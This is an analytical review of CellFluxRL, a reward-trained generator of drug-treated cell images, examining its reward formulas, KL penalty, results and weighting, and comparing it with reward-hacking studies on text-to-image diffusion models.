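Some errors satisfy all six measurements. Suppose an image should contain three nuclei and three cells, and the model puts two nuclei in one cell, one in another, and none in the third. Both counts are right, every nucleus lies inside a cell, and the sizes and shapes can be correct too. Only the classifier could lower the total reward, but it was trained to separate drug classes and may not have learned to detect an empty cell.

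The six measurements also do not capture the arrangement of actin and microtubules, so for a drug that acts mainly on those structures, only the classifier checks whether the response is right.

### The containment formula

The formula that Wu and colleagues print for containment is

$$r_{\text{contain}} = \frac{\text{area}(\text{nucleus}\cap\text{cytoplasm})}{\text{area}(\text{cytoplasm})}.$$

This divides by the wrong area. The fraction of the nucleus that lies inside the cell requires the area of the nucleus in the denominator. The table compares the two versions for a cell with an area of 1,000 pixels. (The cytoplasm mask has to cover the whole cell, including the part under the nucleus, or a correctly placed nucleus would score 0.)

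| Generated cell | Printed formula | Divided by nucleus area |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus of 300 pixels, fully inside | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Nucleus of 300 pixels, half outside | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Nucleus of 600 pixels, fully inside | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Nucleus of 1,400 pixels, covering the cell and spilling out | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The printed formula gives a correct cell a score of 0.30 and gives its highest score to the only impossible cell that is also far too large. Training on this formula alone would reward a model for enlarging its nuclei until they covered the cells.

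The error is almost certainly in the text, not the code. Wu and colleagues describe the reward in words as how fully cytoplasm encloses the nuclei, and the models in their results score between 0.79 and 0.97. Under the printed formula, a score of 0.96 would mean that nuclei covered 96% of the cytoplasm area.

If the code did contain this error, its effect would depend on the other rewards. Suppose nuclei in the example have a mean area of 300 pixels and a standard deviation of 60. Enlarging the largest nucleus by $z$ standard deviations would add $0.06z$ to the printed ratio, or $0.12z$ after weighting, and would lower the nucleus-size reward by $z^2$. The net gain is largest at $z = 0.06$, so the largest nucleus would grow by only about 4 pixels. Smaller nuclei in the same crop could still grow up to its size without penalty.

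The printed formula would do more harm to containment itself. Moving half of the nucleus outside the cell would lower the weighted reward by 0.3 points under that formula, compared with 1.0 under the correct one. Gains in other rewards could then offset a misplaced nucleus much more easily, and this is the fault that Wu and colleagues set out to fix.

### The training loop

Wu and colleagues adapted an algorithm designed for ordinary image generators from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In each round, a slightly outdated copy of the model generates a group of candidate images from one control image and one drug. The candidates differ mainly because CellFlux adds random noise to the control image before transforming it. Zheng and colleagues used groups of 24, and CellFluxRL probably did too, since Wu and colleagues say they did not change any settings they do not list.

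The seven scorers rate every candidate, and the weighted sum is its raw reward $R$. The algorithm then converts this to a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\bar{R}}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward, $Z$ is a scaling constant, and clip limits values to the range from −1 to 1. For a group of four images with rewards of −4, −2, −2 and 0, and $Z=2$, the values of $r$ are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

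Adding 10 points to every reward in the group would leave $r$ unchanged, so training depends only on differences within a group and has no target reward at which to stop. If the candidates already varied as much as real cells do, the ones nearest the class mean would still receive the highest $r$, other rewards being equal, and the next update would make such images more common.

The algorithm next blends the control image $x_0$ with a candidate $\hat{x}_1$, and the target velocity is $v = \hat{x}_1 - x_0$. CellFlux's original training did the same, except that the second image was a photograph of a real treated cell instead of one of the model's own images. Real treated cells now influence training only indirectly, through the classifier, the class means and standard deviations, and what CellFlux had already learned.

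The update has to move the network towards high-reward images and away from low-reward ones. It does this by combining the current network's velocity $v_\theta$ with that of the outdated copy, $v_{\text{old}}$, in two ways:

$$v^+ = (1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+\gamma)\,v_{\text{old}} - \gamma\,v_\theta$$

The positive velocity $v^+$ lies on the same side of the old velocity as the current network's, and the negative velocity $v^-$ lies on the opposite side. The loss is

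$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-r)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(v_\theta \,\Vert\, v_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose that, for a single pixel, the old velocity is 0, a good candidate with $r=1$ implies a velocity of +1, and a bad one with $r=0$ implies −1. With $\gamma=1$, $v^+$ equals $v_\theta$ and $v^-$ equals $-v_\theta$. Without the KL term, the good candidate contributes $(v_\theta-1)^2$ to the loss and the bad one contributes $(-v_\theta+1)^2$. Both are smallest at $v_\theta=1$, so the bad candidate moves the network in the same direction as the good one. If both candidates had $r=0.5$, their effects would cancel and the best velocity would remain 0.

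The negative term matters in practice. When Zheng and colleagues removed it, rewards collapsed almost at once.

After each round, the outdated copy moves part of the way towards the current network:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

With $\eta=0$ the copy is replaced completely each time. Zheng and colleagues found that this gives fast early progress but makes training unstable, while $\eta=0.9$ makes training slow. They start with a small value and increase it. CellFluxRL was trained for 1,200 steps, which took 32 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

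### What the KL penalty refers to

Zheng and colleagues' published loss has no KL term. Wu and colleagues added one, with $\beta=1$, to prevent reward hacking. They say it keeps the model close to pretrained CellFlux, but in the loss they print, both in the main text and in the full algorithm, the term measures divergence from the outdated copy, which changes during training.

A moving reference gives much weaker protection. Suppose each round fully solved its own penalised problem, starting from the previous round's distribution. Every round would then multiply the probability of an image by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale, with $r$ standing for the reward itself. After $k$ rounds the result would be

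$$p_k(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{k\,r(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Ten such rounds at $\beta=1$ would have the same effect as a single penalty of 0.1. For a perfect starting model and a single squared-deviation reward, that would reduce the variance to about 5% of the real value, compared with 33% for a fixed reference at $\beta=1$.

Actual training steps are far smaller than these idealised rounds, so the calculation does not predict how far CellFluxRL moved. It shows that the penalty as printed limits how fast the model drifts but not how far it drifts in total. If the code uses pretrained CellFlux as the reference, as the paper's text implies, this problem disappears.

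### Results

Wu and colleagues tested the models on BBBC021. The "best of 4" column shows CellFluxRL with best-of-4 selection by total reward.

| Score | CellFlux | CellFluxRL | CellFluxRL, best of 4 | IMPA | PhenDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoA probability | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Containment | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Roundness | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.32 | −0.24 |
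| Nucleus size | −2.21 | −1.04 | −0.38 | −1.02 | −0.88 |
| Cytoplasm size | −1.09 | −0.65 | −0.41 | −1.59 | −0.97 |
| Nucleus count | −0.83 | −0.53 | −0.28 | −1.05 | −2.61 |
| Cytoplasm count | −1.03 | −0.68 | −0.33 | −1.39 | −3.22 |
| Weighted total | −2.44 | 0.46 | 3.15 | −3.19 | −5.20 |
| FID (lower is better) | 20.36 | 24.01 | 23.19 | 35.70 | 41.94 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

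Reward training improved all seven scores, and selection improved them all again. The paper's text gives totals of −4.44 for CellFlux, −1.54 for CellFluxRL and 1.17 with selection, which differ from those in the table. The table's totals are consistent with the weights. For CellFlux, the MoA and containment terms are 5 × 0.26 + 2 × 0.88 = 3.06, and the other five scores add up to −5.50, which gives −2.44.

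The totals in the text are all lower by 2.0, apart from rounding. This difference would arise if containment were scored as the fraction minus 1, so that a perfectly contained nucleus scored 0, and then multiplied by its weight of 2. An earlier version of the reward may have worked this way. Training raises the total by 2.90 points under either version.

Nucleus size accounts for 1.17 points of the 2.90-point gain, by far the largest share. MoA contributes 0.40 despite its weight of 5, and containment contributes 0.16. The five squared-deviation rewards together supply 81% of the gain. The total alone does not show that most of the improvement came from sizes, counts and shapes, or that the drug-specific part was fairly small.

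Containment gives the clearest evidence of better anatomy, as the share of the nuclei outside the cytoplasm fell from 12% with CellFlux to 4% with CellFluxRL. PhenDiff's share was 9%, lower than CellFlux's, even though its images are blurry. PhenDiff also did slightly better than CellFluxRL on roundness and nucleus size, so a model can score well on one measurement and still produce poor images.

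### Comparison with the expected score of real cells

Wu and colleagues did not run the seven scorers on real images. But real images should average −1 on the two sizes and two counts, because these rewards use squared deviations and Wu and colleagues define $\sigma_s$ as the standard deviation across real images of the class. This holds for any mixture of classes, although test images with a different mixture of drugs within a class could average somewhat more or less.

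Removing a score's minus sign and taking the square root gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance of generated images from the real class mean, in real standard deviations. This distance includes both the error in the generated mean and the variation around it, so it is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the generated images, averaged over classes in the same way. Real images would be at 100% in the table.

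| Measurement | CellFlux | CellFluxRL | CellFluxRL, best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus size | 149% | 102% | 62% |
| Cytoplasm size | 104% | 81% | 64% |
| Nucleus count | 91% | 73% | 53% |
| Cytoplasm count | 101% | 82% | 57% |

Nucleus size probably became more realistic during training. The sizes of CellFlux's nuclei were much too far from the class mean, because their average was wrong, they varied too much, or both. Training brought the typical distance from the mean almost exactly to that of real images.

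The other three measurements began close to 100% and moved away from it. Wu and colleagues count these changes as improvements because the rewards rose, but a score above −1 means the images cluster more tightly around the class mean than real ones do. With best-of-4 selection, all four measurements cluster too tightly. The standard deviation of the nucleus count is at most 53% of the real value, so the variance is at most 28% of the real variance.

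The actual variation could be even smaller, because any error in the mean accounts for part of the distance. Counts must also be whole numbers. If real images in a class averaged 2.5 nuclei with a standard deviation of 1, an image with two or three nuclei would score −0.25, the highest possible score. A best-of-4 average of −0.28 would then leave hardly any room for variation.

These figures are inferred from average rewards because Wu and colleagues report no variances. They do not prove that training reduced the variation. CellFlux's score of −1.03 for cytoplasm count could have come from half the real variance plus an error in the mean, and training could have corrected the mean without changing the variance. The trained images would then be better than before, but still too uniform.

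Rare extreme images could also explain part of the gap. Suppose segmentation failures give 2% of real images badly wrong counts, which average 7 units above the rest, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The failures would raise the overall variance to about 1.96. A generator that matched the other 98% perfectly but never produced the failures would score about −0.52, even though it had lost no biological variation. Running the same scorers on held-out real images and reporting the variance and most extreme values for each measurement would distinguish between these explanations.

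Roundness is harder to interpret because CellFlux scored −0.34 before any reward training, and PhenDiff and IMPA scored about the same. All three models may produce nuclei that are too uniform, or the scores may reflect the definition of $\sigma$, which is less clear for this reward. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation among individual nuclei, averaging over the nuclei in a crop would reduce the variation. With three independent nuclei in each image, real crops would average about −0.33, close to CellFlux's score. The roundness scores therefore cannot show whether training made the nuclei more or less realistic.

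### What best-of-4 selection adds

Wu and colleagues report that all seven scores improve steadily as the number of candidates grows, for both CellFlux and CellFluxRL, and that CellFluxRL scores higher for any given number. The rise in the total is guaranteed, because adding a candidate can never lower the highest reward in a group. The improvement in every separate score is somewhat informative, because selection could have raised the total while lowering one of them.

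Selection had a different effect from training. MoA contributed 1.10 points of selection's 2.69-point gain, and nucleus size contributed 0.66. Containment contributed only 0.02 because it was already close to its maximum.

The large rise in MoA probability, from 0.34 to 0.56, is weaker evidence of correct drug responses than it appears. To choose among four images, the program has to know the drug's mode of action, because both the classifier reward and the class means depend on it. The selected image is then judged by how well it matches that same label. Suppose a model ignored the drug and drew each of 12 equally common classes at random, and suppose the classifier never made mistakes. A single image would match the right class 8% of the time. Keeping the best of four would raise this to

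$$1 - \left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^4 \approx 29\%,$$

although the model still knew nothing about the drug. For a new compound with an unknown mode of action, the program could not compute the reward at all, so this form of selection is unavailable where a prediction would be most useful.

Reward training also needs the labels, but only for the drugs in the training set. A single image from the trained model is therefore a fairer test. On this test, the classifier's MoA accuracy rose modestly, from 61% on CellFlux's images to 66% on CellFluxRL's.

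Wu and colleagues do not report the accuracy after selection, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Across PhenDiff, IMPA, CellFlux and CellFluxRL, accuracy rises almost linearly with average probability. Extending that line to a probability of 0.56 gives an accuracy of about 79%. The *CellFlow* preprint reports 72.4% for real images, so the selected images may well be easier to classify than real ones. However, 0.56 is well beyond the range of the four models, and the two papers' accuracies for CellFlux itself differ by ten points, so the estimate is only a reason to measure the actual accuracy.

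In Wu and colleagues' example images, CellFluxRL does better than CellFlux at reproducing drug effects such as cell rounding under etoposide and shrinkage under AZ138. Their appendix adds comparisons between CellFluxRL with best-of-4 selection and ordinary CellFlux, in cases where CellFlux had failed. These comparisons illustrate what a correction looks like, but they cannot be used to estimate how often training corrects a failure or introduces a new one.

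### Whether the rewards agree with the real distribution

Wu and colleagues argue that the rewards complement the original training objective. Real treated cells have the properties that the rewards measure: their nuclei lie inside the cytoplasm, and their sizes and counts fit the drug's mode of action. The pixel-based loss may give these properties too little weight, so rewarding them directly should bring the generated distribution closer to the real one. Wu and colleagues call this "targeted distributional alignment".

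The argument is strongest for containment. If every real nucleus lies inside its cell, the real distribution earns the highest possible score, so a model cannot exceed it. Segmentation errors would put the measured real-data score somewhat below 1, perhaps below CellFluxRL's 0.96, but raising this reward should not by itself remove natural variation between cells. Nucleus size also supports the argument as long as the score is below −1, because in that range a higher reward can bring the population closer to the real one.

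For the squared-deviation rewards in general, the argument wrongly equates having the right average with earning the highest reward. A model would earn the highest reward by generating identical, average cells. Once its reward reaches −1, the changes that raise the reward further differ from those that bring the model closer to the real distribution. CellFluxRL appears to have passed −1 on three of the four size and count measurements, and best-of-4 selection passes it on all four.

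Whole-distribution scores give the argument little support. FID rose 18% during reward training, from 20.36 to 24.01, while KID fell slightly, from 0.015 to 0.014. Wu and colleagues describe the FID as competitive and the KID as state of the art. Jones and colleagues observed that KID tends to score realistic images better than diverse ones, so a loss of variety could raise FID without raising KID. A change in texture could also raise FID, and the drop in KID may be due to chance, since it is small and the results have no error bars.

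Best-of-4 selection made the sizes and counts more uniform, yet FID improved slightly, to 23.19, while KID worsened to 0.016. Loss of variety alone does not explain these results. Selection may have discarded enough badly drawn images to lower FID by more than the reduced variation raised it. FID also responds weakly to a moderate loss of variation, and cell counts may have little effect on Inception features.

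The case for reward training would be stronger if the training targeted the scores of real images instead of the highest scores, for example by matching the mean and variance of each candidate group's scores to those of real images. The groups in CellFluxRL's training would need to change for this, because each starts from a single control image and should not be expected to vary as much as a whole population of treated cells.

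## Training on one reward compared with training on several

All seven scores rose in CellFluxRL, but training on fewer rewards might have raised them too. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained seven more versions of CellFlux, each on a single reward, and scored every version on all seven.

### Seven models with one reward each

Wu and colleagues do not report totals for these models, so the last column of the table gives totals calculated from their reported scores, using the weights from their main experiment (5 for MoA, 2 for containment and 1 for each of the others). The final total is 0.44 here but 0.46 in the main results because of rounding.

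| Trained on | MoA | Containment | Roundness | Nucleus size | Cytoplasm size | Nucleus count | Cytoplasm count | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (CellFlux) | 0.26 | 0.88 | −0.34 | −2.21 | −1.09 | −0.83 | −1.03 | −2.44 |
| MoA | 0.41 | 0.85 | −0.34 | −3.32 | −1.20 | −0.76 | −0.92 | −2.78 |
| Containment | 0.20 | 0.98 | −0.33 | −1.72 | −0.55 | −0.90 | −1.07 | −1.61 |
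| Roundness | 0.26 | 0.91 | −0.20 | −2.33 | −0.92 | −0.69 | −0.91 | −1.91 |
| Nucleus size | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.92 | −0.82 | −0.95 | −0.37 |
| Cytoplasm size | 0.21 | 0.98 | −0.34 | −1.78 | −0.50 | −0.88 | −1.06 | −1.55 |
| Nucleus count | 0.28 | 0.87 | −0.27 | −2.91 | −1.11 | −0.48 | −0.63 | −2.27 |
| Cytoplasm count | 0.28 | 0.94 | −0.30 | −2.85 | −0.80 | −0.51 | −0.58 | −1.79 |
| All seven | 0.34 | 0.96 | −0.26 | −1.04 | −0.65 | −0.53 | −0.68 | 0.44 |

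Training on the MoA reward alone raised the classifier's probability for the correct class from 0.26 to 0.41, the highest value in the table. But the nucleus-size score fell from −2.21 to −3.32, so the typical distance of the largest nucleus from its class mean grew from about 1.5 to 1.8 standard deviations of the real data. The share of nuclei outside the cytoplasm also rose, from 12% to 15%. Of the seven models, only this one had a lower total score than the untrained CellFlux.

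The change in nucleus size could come from the exaggeration that classifiers reward. But Wu and colleagues do not report whether the nuclei became too large or too small, and a few nuclei of very wrong size can dominate an average of squared deviations.

Whether the total rises or falls also depends on the weights. With MoA weighted at 5, its gain adds 0.76 points and the changes in the other six scores subtract 1.10. With a weight above 7.2 on MoA, the same model would have had a higher total than CellFlux. The fall in nucleus size is stronger evidence of harm than the fall in the total because it doesn't depend on the choice of weights.

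The model trained on containment and the one trained on cytoplasm size had almost identical scores, differing by no more than 0.06 on any measure. Both models probably learned to draw more cytoplasm, which covers stray nuclei and brings undersized cells closer to the normal size. If so, two of the seven rewards were largely correcting the same fault. Both models improved on CellFlux's anatomy but scored lower on MoA, at 0.20 and 0.21, which means the drug's effect was harder to recognise in their images.

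Training on nucleus size, by contrast, improved all six of the other scores and achieved 72% of the combined model's gain in the total. The error in nucleus size was large to begin with. Of the 42 scores across the seven models for criteria that the model did not train on, 25 improved, 14 worsened and 3 stayed the same to within rounding. Training on one reward was therefore not always harmful, but the harm could not be detected from that reward, because it rose in all seven models.

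### What the combined model gives up

The seven-reward model is second or third best on every criterion and best on none. It keeps 74–85% of the corresponding specialist's gain in containment, the two sizes and the two counts, but only 54% in roundness and 51% in MoA. MoA loses the most even though it has the largest weight, and a likely reason is that it conflicts with containment and cytoplasm size.

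Giving up some of the gain is an advantage for the sizes and counts, because real images should average −1 on these four scores and all four specialists went past that. The table gives the typical distance from the class mean as a percentage of the distance for real images.

| Measurement | Specialist | All seven rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus size | 84% | 102% |
| Cytoplasm size | 70% | 81% |
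| Nucleus count | 69% | 73% |
| Cytoplasm count | 76% | 82% |

Competition between the rewards seems to have limited how far the model moved towards the average cell, but it did not stop the movement, since three of the four values are still well below 100%. This comparison can't be made for MoA because the average for real images is missing.

### How much the weights matter

The weights determine how much a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. An increase of 0.1 in MoA probability adds 0.5 to the total, and a drop of 0.25 in containment subtracts 0.5. An image with a quarter of its nuclear area outside the cell can therefore score the same as an image with none outside, if the classifier is 10 percentage points more confident about the first image's drug class. A biologist would reject the first image however confident the classifier was.

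For sizes and counts, the trade-off depends on how far the cell already is from the mean. The same 0.5 points would offset moving a nucleus from the mean to 0.7 standard deviations away, but only from 3 standard deviations to 3.08. These terms therefore penalize extreme cells strongly and have little effect on ordinary ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version without hand-chosen weights. They rescaled the rewards by min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value of a reward and divides by its range, so that each runs from 0 to 1:

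| Score | CellFlux | Hand-chosen weights | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoA | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Containment | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Roundness | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Nucleus size | −2.21 | −1.04 | −1.34 |
| Cytoplasm size | −1.09 | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| Nucleus count | −0.83 | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cytoplasm count | −1.03 | −0.68 | −0.62 |

All seven scores still improved, so that finding does not depend on the exact weights, but the MoA gain shrank by three quarters. The true loss may be larger, because the text on this experiment describes the results as coming from the model with best-of-4 selection, although the table's heading names only CellFluxRL. If selection contributed, training alone may have barely improved MoA.

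### The test of the KL penalty

Wu and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty from 1.0 to 1.3. The structural, size and count scores improved with a smaller weight, while MoA improved slightly with a larger one. They take this to mean that biological accuracy requires larger changes to the model than anatomical accuracy does.

That reading seems backwards, because a larger weight keeps the model closer to its starting point, so MoA did best when the model changed least. A simpler explanation may be that a stronger penalty protects MoA by limiting the effect of the containment and cytoplasm size rewards, since training on either one alone lowers MoA. The effect on MoA was slight, so it could also be chance.

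The range of penalty weights was too narrow to show whether the penalty prevents reward hacking. For a perfect starting model and a single squared-deviation reward, raising the weight from 1.0 to 1.3 would increase the variance at the optimum only from 33% to 39% of the real value. A run with no penalty, or with a tenth of it, would have been a much stronger test.

### Reward hacking in text-to-image models

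Researchers have run better-controlled versions of this comparison on text-to-image models, which generate everyday scenes instead of cells but are trained with closely related methods.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained two sizes of a model called Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used three rewards:

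- HPS, which predicts human preference and responds strongly to visual appeal
- GDino, an object detector that checks for the requested objects
- ORM, a language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

They trained one model on each reward and another on HPS and GDino together, for about 3,000 steps, and tracked eight scores during training.

The models mostly improved on scores similar to the reward they were trained on. Training on GDino or ORM lowered scores for visual quality, and training on HPS lowered scores for showing the right objects. With HPS, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on HPS also produced oversaturated colours, while training on GDino or ORM produced plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours still looked unnatural.

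Every version, including the combined one, produced structural artefacts such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one containing an artefact. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. GDino scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. None of the three rewards could reliably penalise the artefacts, so combining them could not either.

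To address this, they added another reward, ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that an existing vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. About 200 example pictures were enough to tune the wording of the question. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the pairs. The table gives realism scores on a benchmark judged by GPT-4o. The last row is T2I-R1, an earlier method that combines HPS, GDino, ORM and a question-answering model.

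| Rewards | Realism, 1B | 1B with ArtifactReward | Realism, 7B | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Four rewards (T2I-R1) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

For the 7B model, going from two rewards to four raised realism by 0.02, while adding ArtifactReward to the original two raised it by 0.08. What a new reward can detect seems to matter more than how many rewards there are. Adding ArtifactReward also lowered the score for visual appeal from 0.68 to 0.59.

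The cell-image equivalent would be a detector for faults that the seven rewards miss, such as a cell without a nucleus or an impossible arrangement of microtubules. A biologist could label 200 generated images in an afternoon. It is much less certain that a general vision-language model could learn to spot such faults in fluorescence images.

### Better starting models have more to lose

Training on HPS raised realism in the small Janus-Pro model and lowered it in the large one. The small model started out so poor that even a flawed reward improved it. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, reward training made nucleus size more accurate in CellFlux because the starting error was large.

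Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, provide further evidence for this, using the same algorithm as CellFluxRL. They trained two current models, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, and asked an AI judge to compare each trained model's pictures with those of the untrained one. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The rewards were a preference score learned from about five million human votes, a checklist of what the prompt requests, and a checklist of what the picture should leave out. (All the Ideogram-4 runs also had a reward for correct lettering.)

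| Rewards | Win rate, FLUX.2-dev | Win rate, Ideogram-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 51% | 27% |
| Preference and requested content | 59% | 40% |
| Preference, requested content and exclusions | 64% | 55% |

Ideogram-4 was the stronger model before training, but training on the preference reward alone made it much worse. These results come from the best of five checkpoints in each run, so stopping at a better point would not have prevented the damage. On FLUX.2-dev, the preference reward kept rising while actual quality levelled off and then declined. Each added reward improved both models, although Ban and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

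Image-based virtual cell models may become easier to damage in this way as they approach the real-data score. The noise-start model of Jones and colleagues has a much better FID than CellFlux, so training it on the same seven rewards would show whether those rewards still help a model with fewer errors to correct.

### A penalty that slows hacking without preventing it

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects, numbers and colours specified in the prompt. The models learned to draw the right objects but simplified the composition and often left out the background. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, runs with and without it produced pictures with similar faults.

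The theory of KL penalties predicts this. At the penalised optimum, the strength β only determines how far the model moves along a single path of distributions, along which the average reward rises steadily. Two runs that follow this path and have the same average reward therefore produce the same distribution of images. Real training may not follow the path exactly, but stopping a run with a weaker penalty early can give much the same result as training for longer with a stronger one.

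Adding HPS as another reward gave richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts. The shortcuts could still dominate with enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping. Their evidence of hacking is example pictures, with no count of how often each fault occurred. *MammothModa2* (2025) also gives example pictures without counts. It reports clear hacking by step 100 when training on one reward, for either lettering or human preference, and much less when training on a mixture of rewards.

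### The price of combining rewards elsewhere

Text-to-image models also lose part of each specialist's gain when they train on several rewards. Liang and colleagues trained models on GenEval, HPS and CLIP, a measure of how well the picture matches the prompt. With the newer version of Stable Diffusion, the combined model kept 93% of the specialist's gain on GenEval, 73% on HPS and 66% on CLIP. These losses could come from conflict between the rewards, but also from less training on each one, because each reward supplied only a third of the prompts over the same number of iterations.

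*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) trained a model jointly on rewards for human preference, correct objects and a balanced range of skin tones. Training on preference alone made the range of skin tones less balanced, and training on balance alone lowered the preference score. The joint model improved on the starting model in all three. The paper reports that it achieved over 80% of the performance of each model trained on a single reward, but this compares total scores, which include what the starting model already scored. As a share of each single-reward model's gain over the starting model, the joint model's gain was 84% for preference, 77% for balance and 66% for correct objects.

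CellFluxRL's 51% for MoA is low by comparison. The weights, the length of training and the rewards all differ, so the comparison does not show why.

### Normalising each reward separately

Wu and colleagues tried only weighted sums and min-max rescaling on cell images. The methods in the rest of this section come from work on ordinary pictures, and those papers do not test them on cells.

Even a weight of 5 may give MoA little influence on which candidates count as good. If MoA probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 among the candidates and the nucleus-size reward has one of 2, the spreads after weighting are 0.5 and 2. Separate normalisation replaces each reward $r_a$ with

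$$z_a = \frac{r_a - \mu_a}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are its current mean and standard deviation, and adds the results. Equal weights then give every reward the same spread. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe a method called Multi-GRPO that does this within each group of candidates. Ban and colleagues normalise over the whole training batch instead.

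That choice matters when a reward is already nearly perfect. Suppose 23 of 24 candidates have their nuclei entirely inside the cell and score 1 for containment, while the other has one pixel of a 300-pixel nucleus outside and scores 0.997. Normalising within the group gives that image a $z$ of −4.8, the lowest value possible in a group of 24, even though the pixel may be a segmentation error. If the standard deviation over the whole batch were 0.05, its $z$ would be about −0.06. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) attributes some reward hacking to such inflated differences and also uses the batch standard deviation.

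### Constraints and vetoes

A hard constraint rejects any image that fails a test, whatever its other scores. Ban and colleagues tested a milder form, a veto. They inspected 205 failures of their trained FLUX.2-dev model and found that it repeatedly exploited the reward in two ways, by adding garbled text that nobody had requested and by producing photographic realism where the prompt specified another style. They built a detector for each exploit. When a detector flags an image, the veto lowers its preference score to the average, unless the score is already below average. Passing the detectors doesn't raise an image's score.

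Ban and colleagues' veto gave a win rate of 63%, compared with 53% when they added the detectors to the sum as an ordinary reward. With a different preference model, the figures were 57% and 42%. They argue that a veto, unlike an added reward, does not give the model a new target to exploit. But the model with no detectors did just as well as the one with the veto, at 64% and 58% on the two preference models. The experiment therefore shows that a veto is a better way to use detectors than an added reward, but not that detectors improve overall quality. Averaging the parameters of the models with and without the veto worked best, at 66% and 63%.

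For cell images, a containment veto would give no reward for a convincing drug effect whenever part of the nucleus lay outside the cell. The relative weighting of the two rewards would then do much less harm, because a high MoA probability could no longer make up for impossible anatomy.

Constraints can also preserve more of the natural variation in sizes and counts. A rule that accepts every nucleus within a certain range gives all of them the same reward, so training does not favor the average one. If real nuclear sizes follow a normal distribution, rejecting everything more than 2 standard deviations from the mean leaves 77% of the variance, and a limit of 3 standard deviations leaves 97%. The squared-deviation reward leaves 33% at its optimum with $\beta=1$. However, the model learns nothing from a group in which every candidate passes or every candidate fails.

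### Rewarding the worst criterion

Another option is to score each image by its weakest criterion, so that a high score on another criterion cannot compensate for it. The criteria first need a common scale. In the earlier example of a weighted sum, one image had a MoA probability of 0.60 and perfect containment, and the other had 0.95 and 0.70. If these raw values were used, the first image would score 0.60 and the second, which is anatomically impossible, would rank higher with 0.70.

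Expressing each score as a number of standard deviations from the mean for real images would correct this. If real images had a mean MoA probability of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a mean containment of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first image's weakest score would be 0.3 standard deviations below the mean and the second's would be 14 below. But a single faulty measurement can distort a reward based on the minimum, and segmentation errors are common enough to make that a serious problem.

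*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) applies a similar idea to one reward at a time. It trains on the lowest reward it can find among pictures that differ very slightly from the generated one, so a picture that scores well only because of an exact pattern of pixels gains little. In tests with HPS as the reward, ordinary training raised HPS while other quality scores fell, and this method raised them all. The method needs the reward's gradient, which an MoA classifier can provide but segmentation software does not.

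### Pareto methods

One image Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto front. Pareto methods try to move images towards this front, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how much of one reward to give up for a gain in another.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, used two rewards for matching the prompt and two for human preference. Training for 400 steps on CLIP alone, one of the prompt rewards, raised both prompt scores by 6–7% but lowered the preference scores by 3–4%. Their own method generates 50 pictures per prompt, finds the Pareto front, and trains the model to bring dominated pictures closer to it. They measured how often the trained model's picture beat the original model's on all four rewards.

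| Training method | Better on all four rewards | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Best single reward (HP) | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Best weighted sum | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Pareto method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

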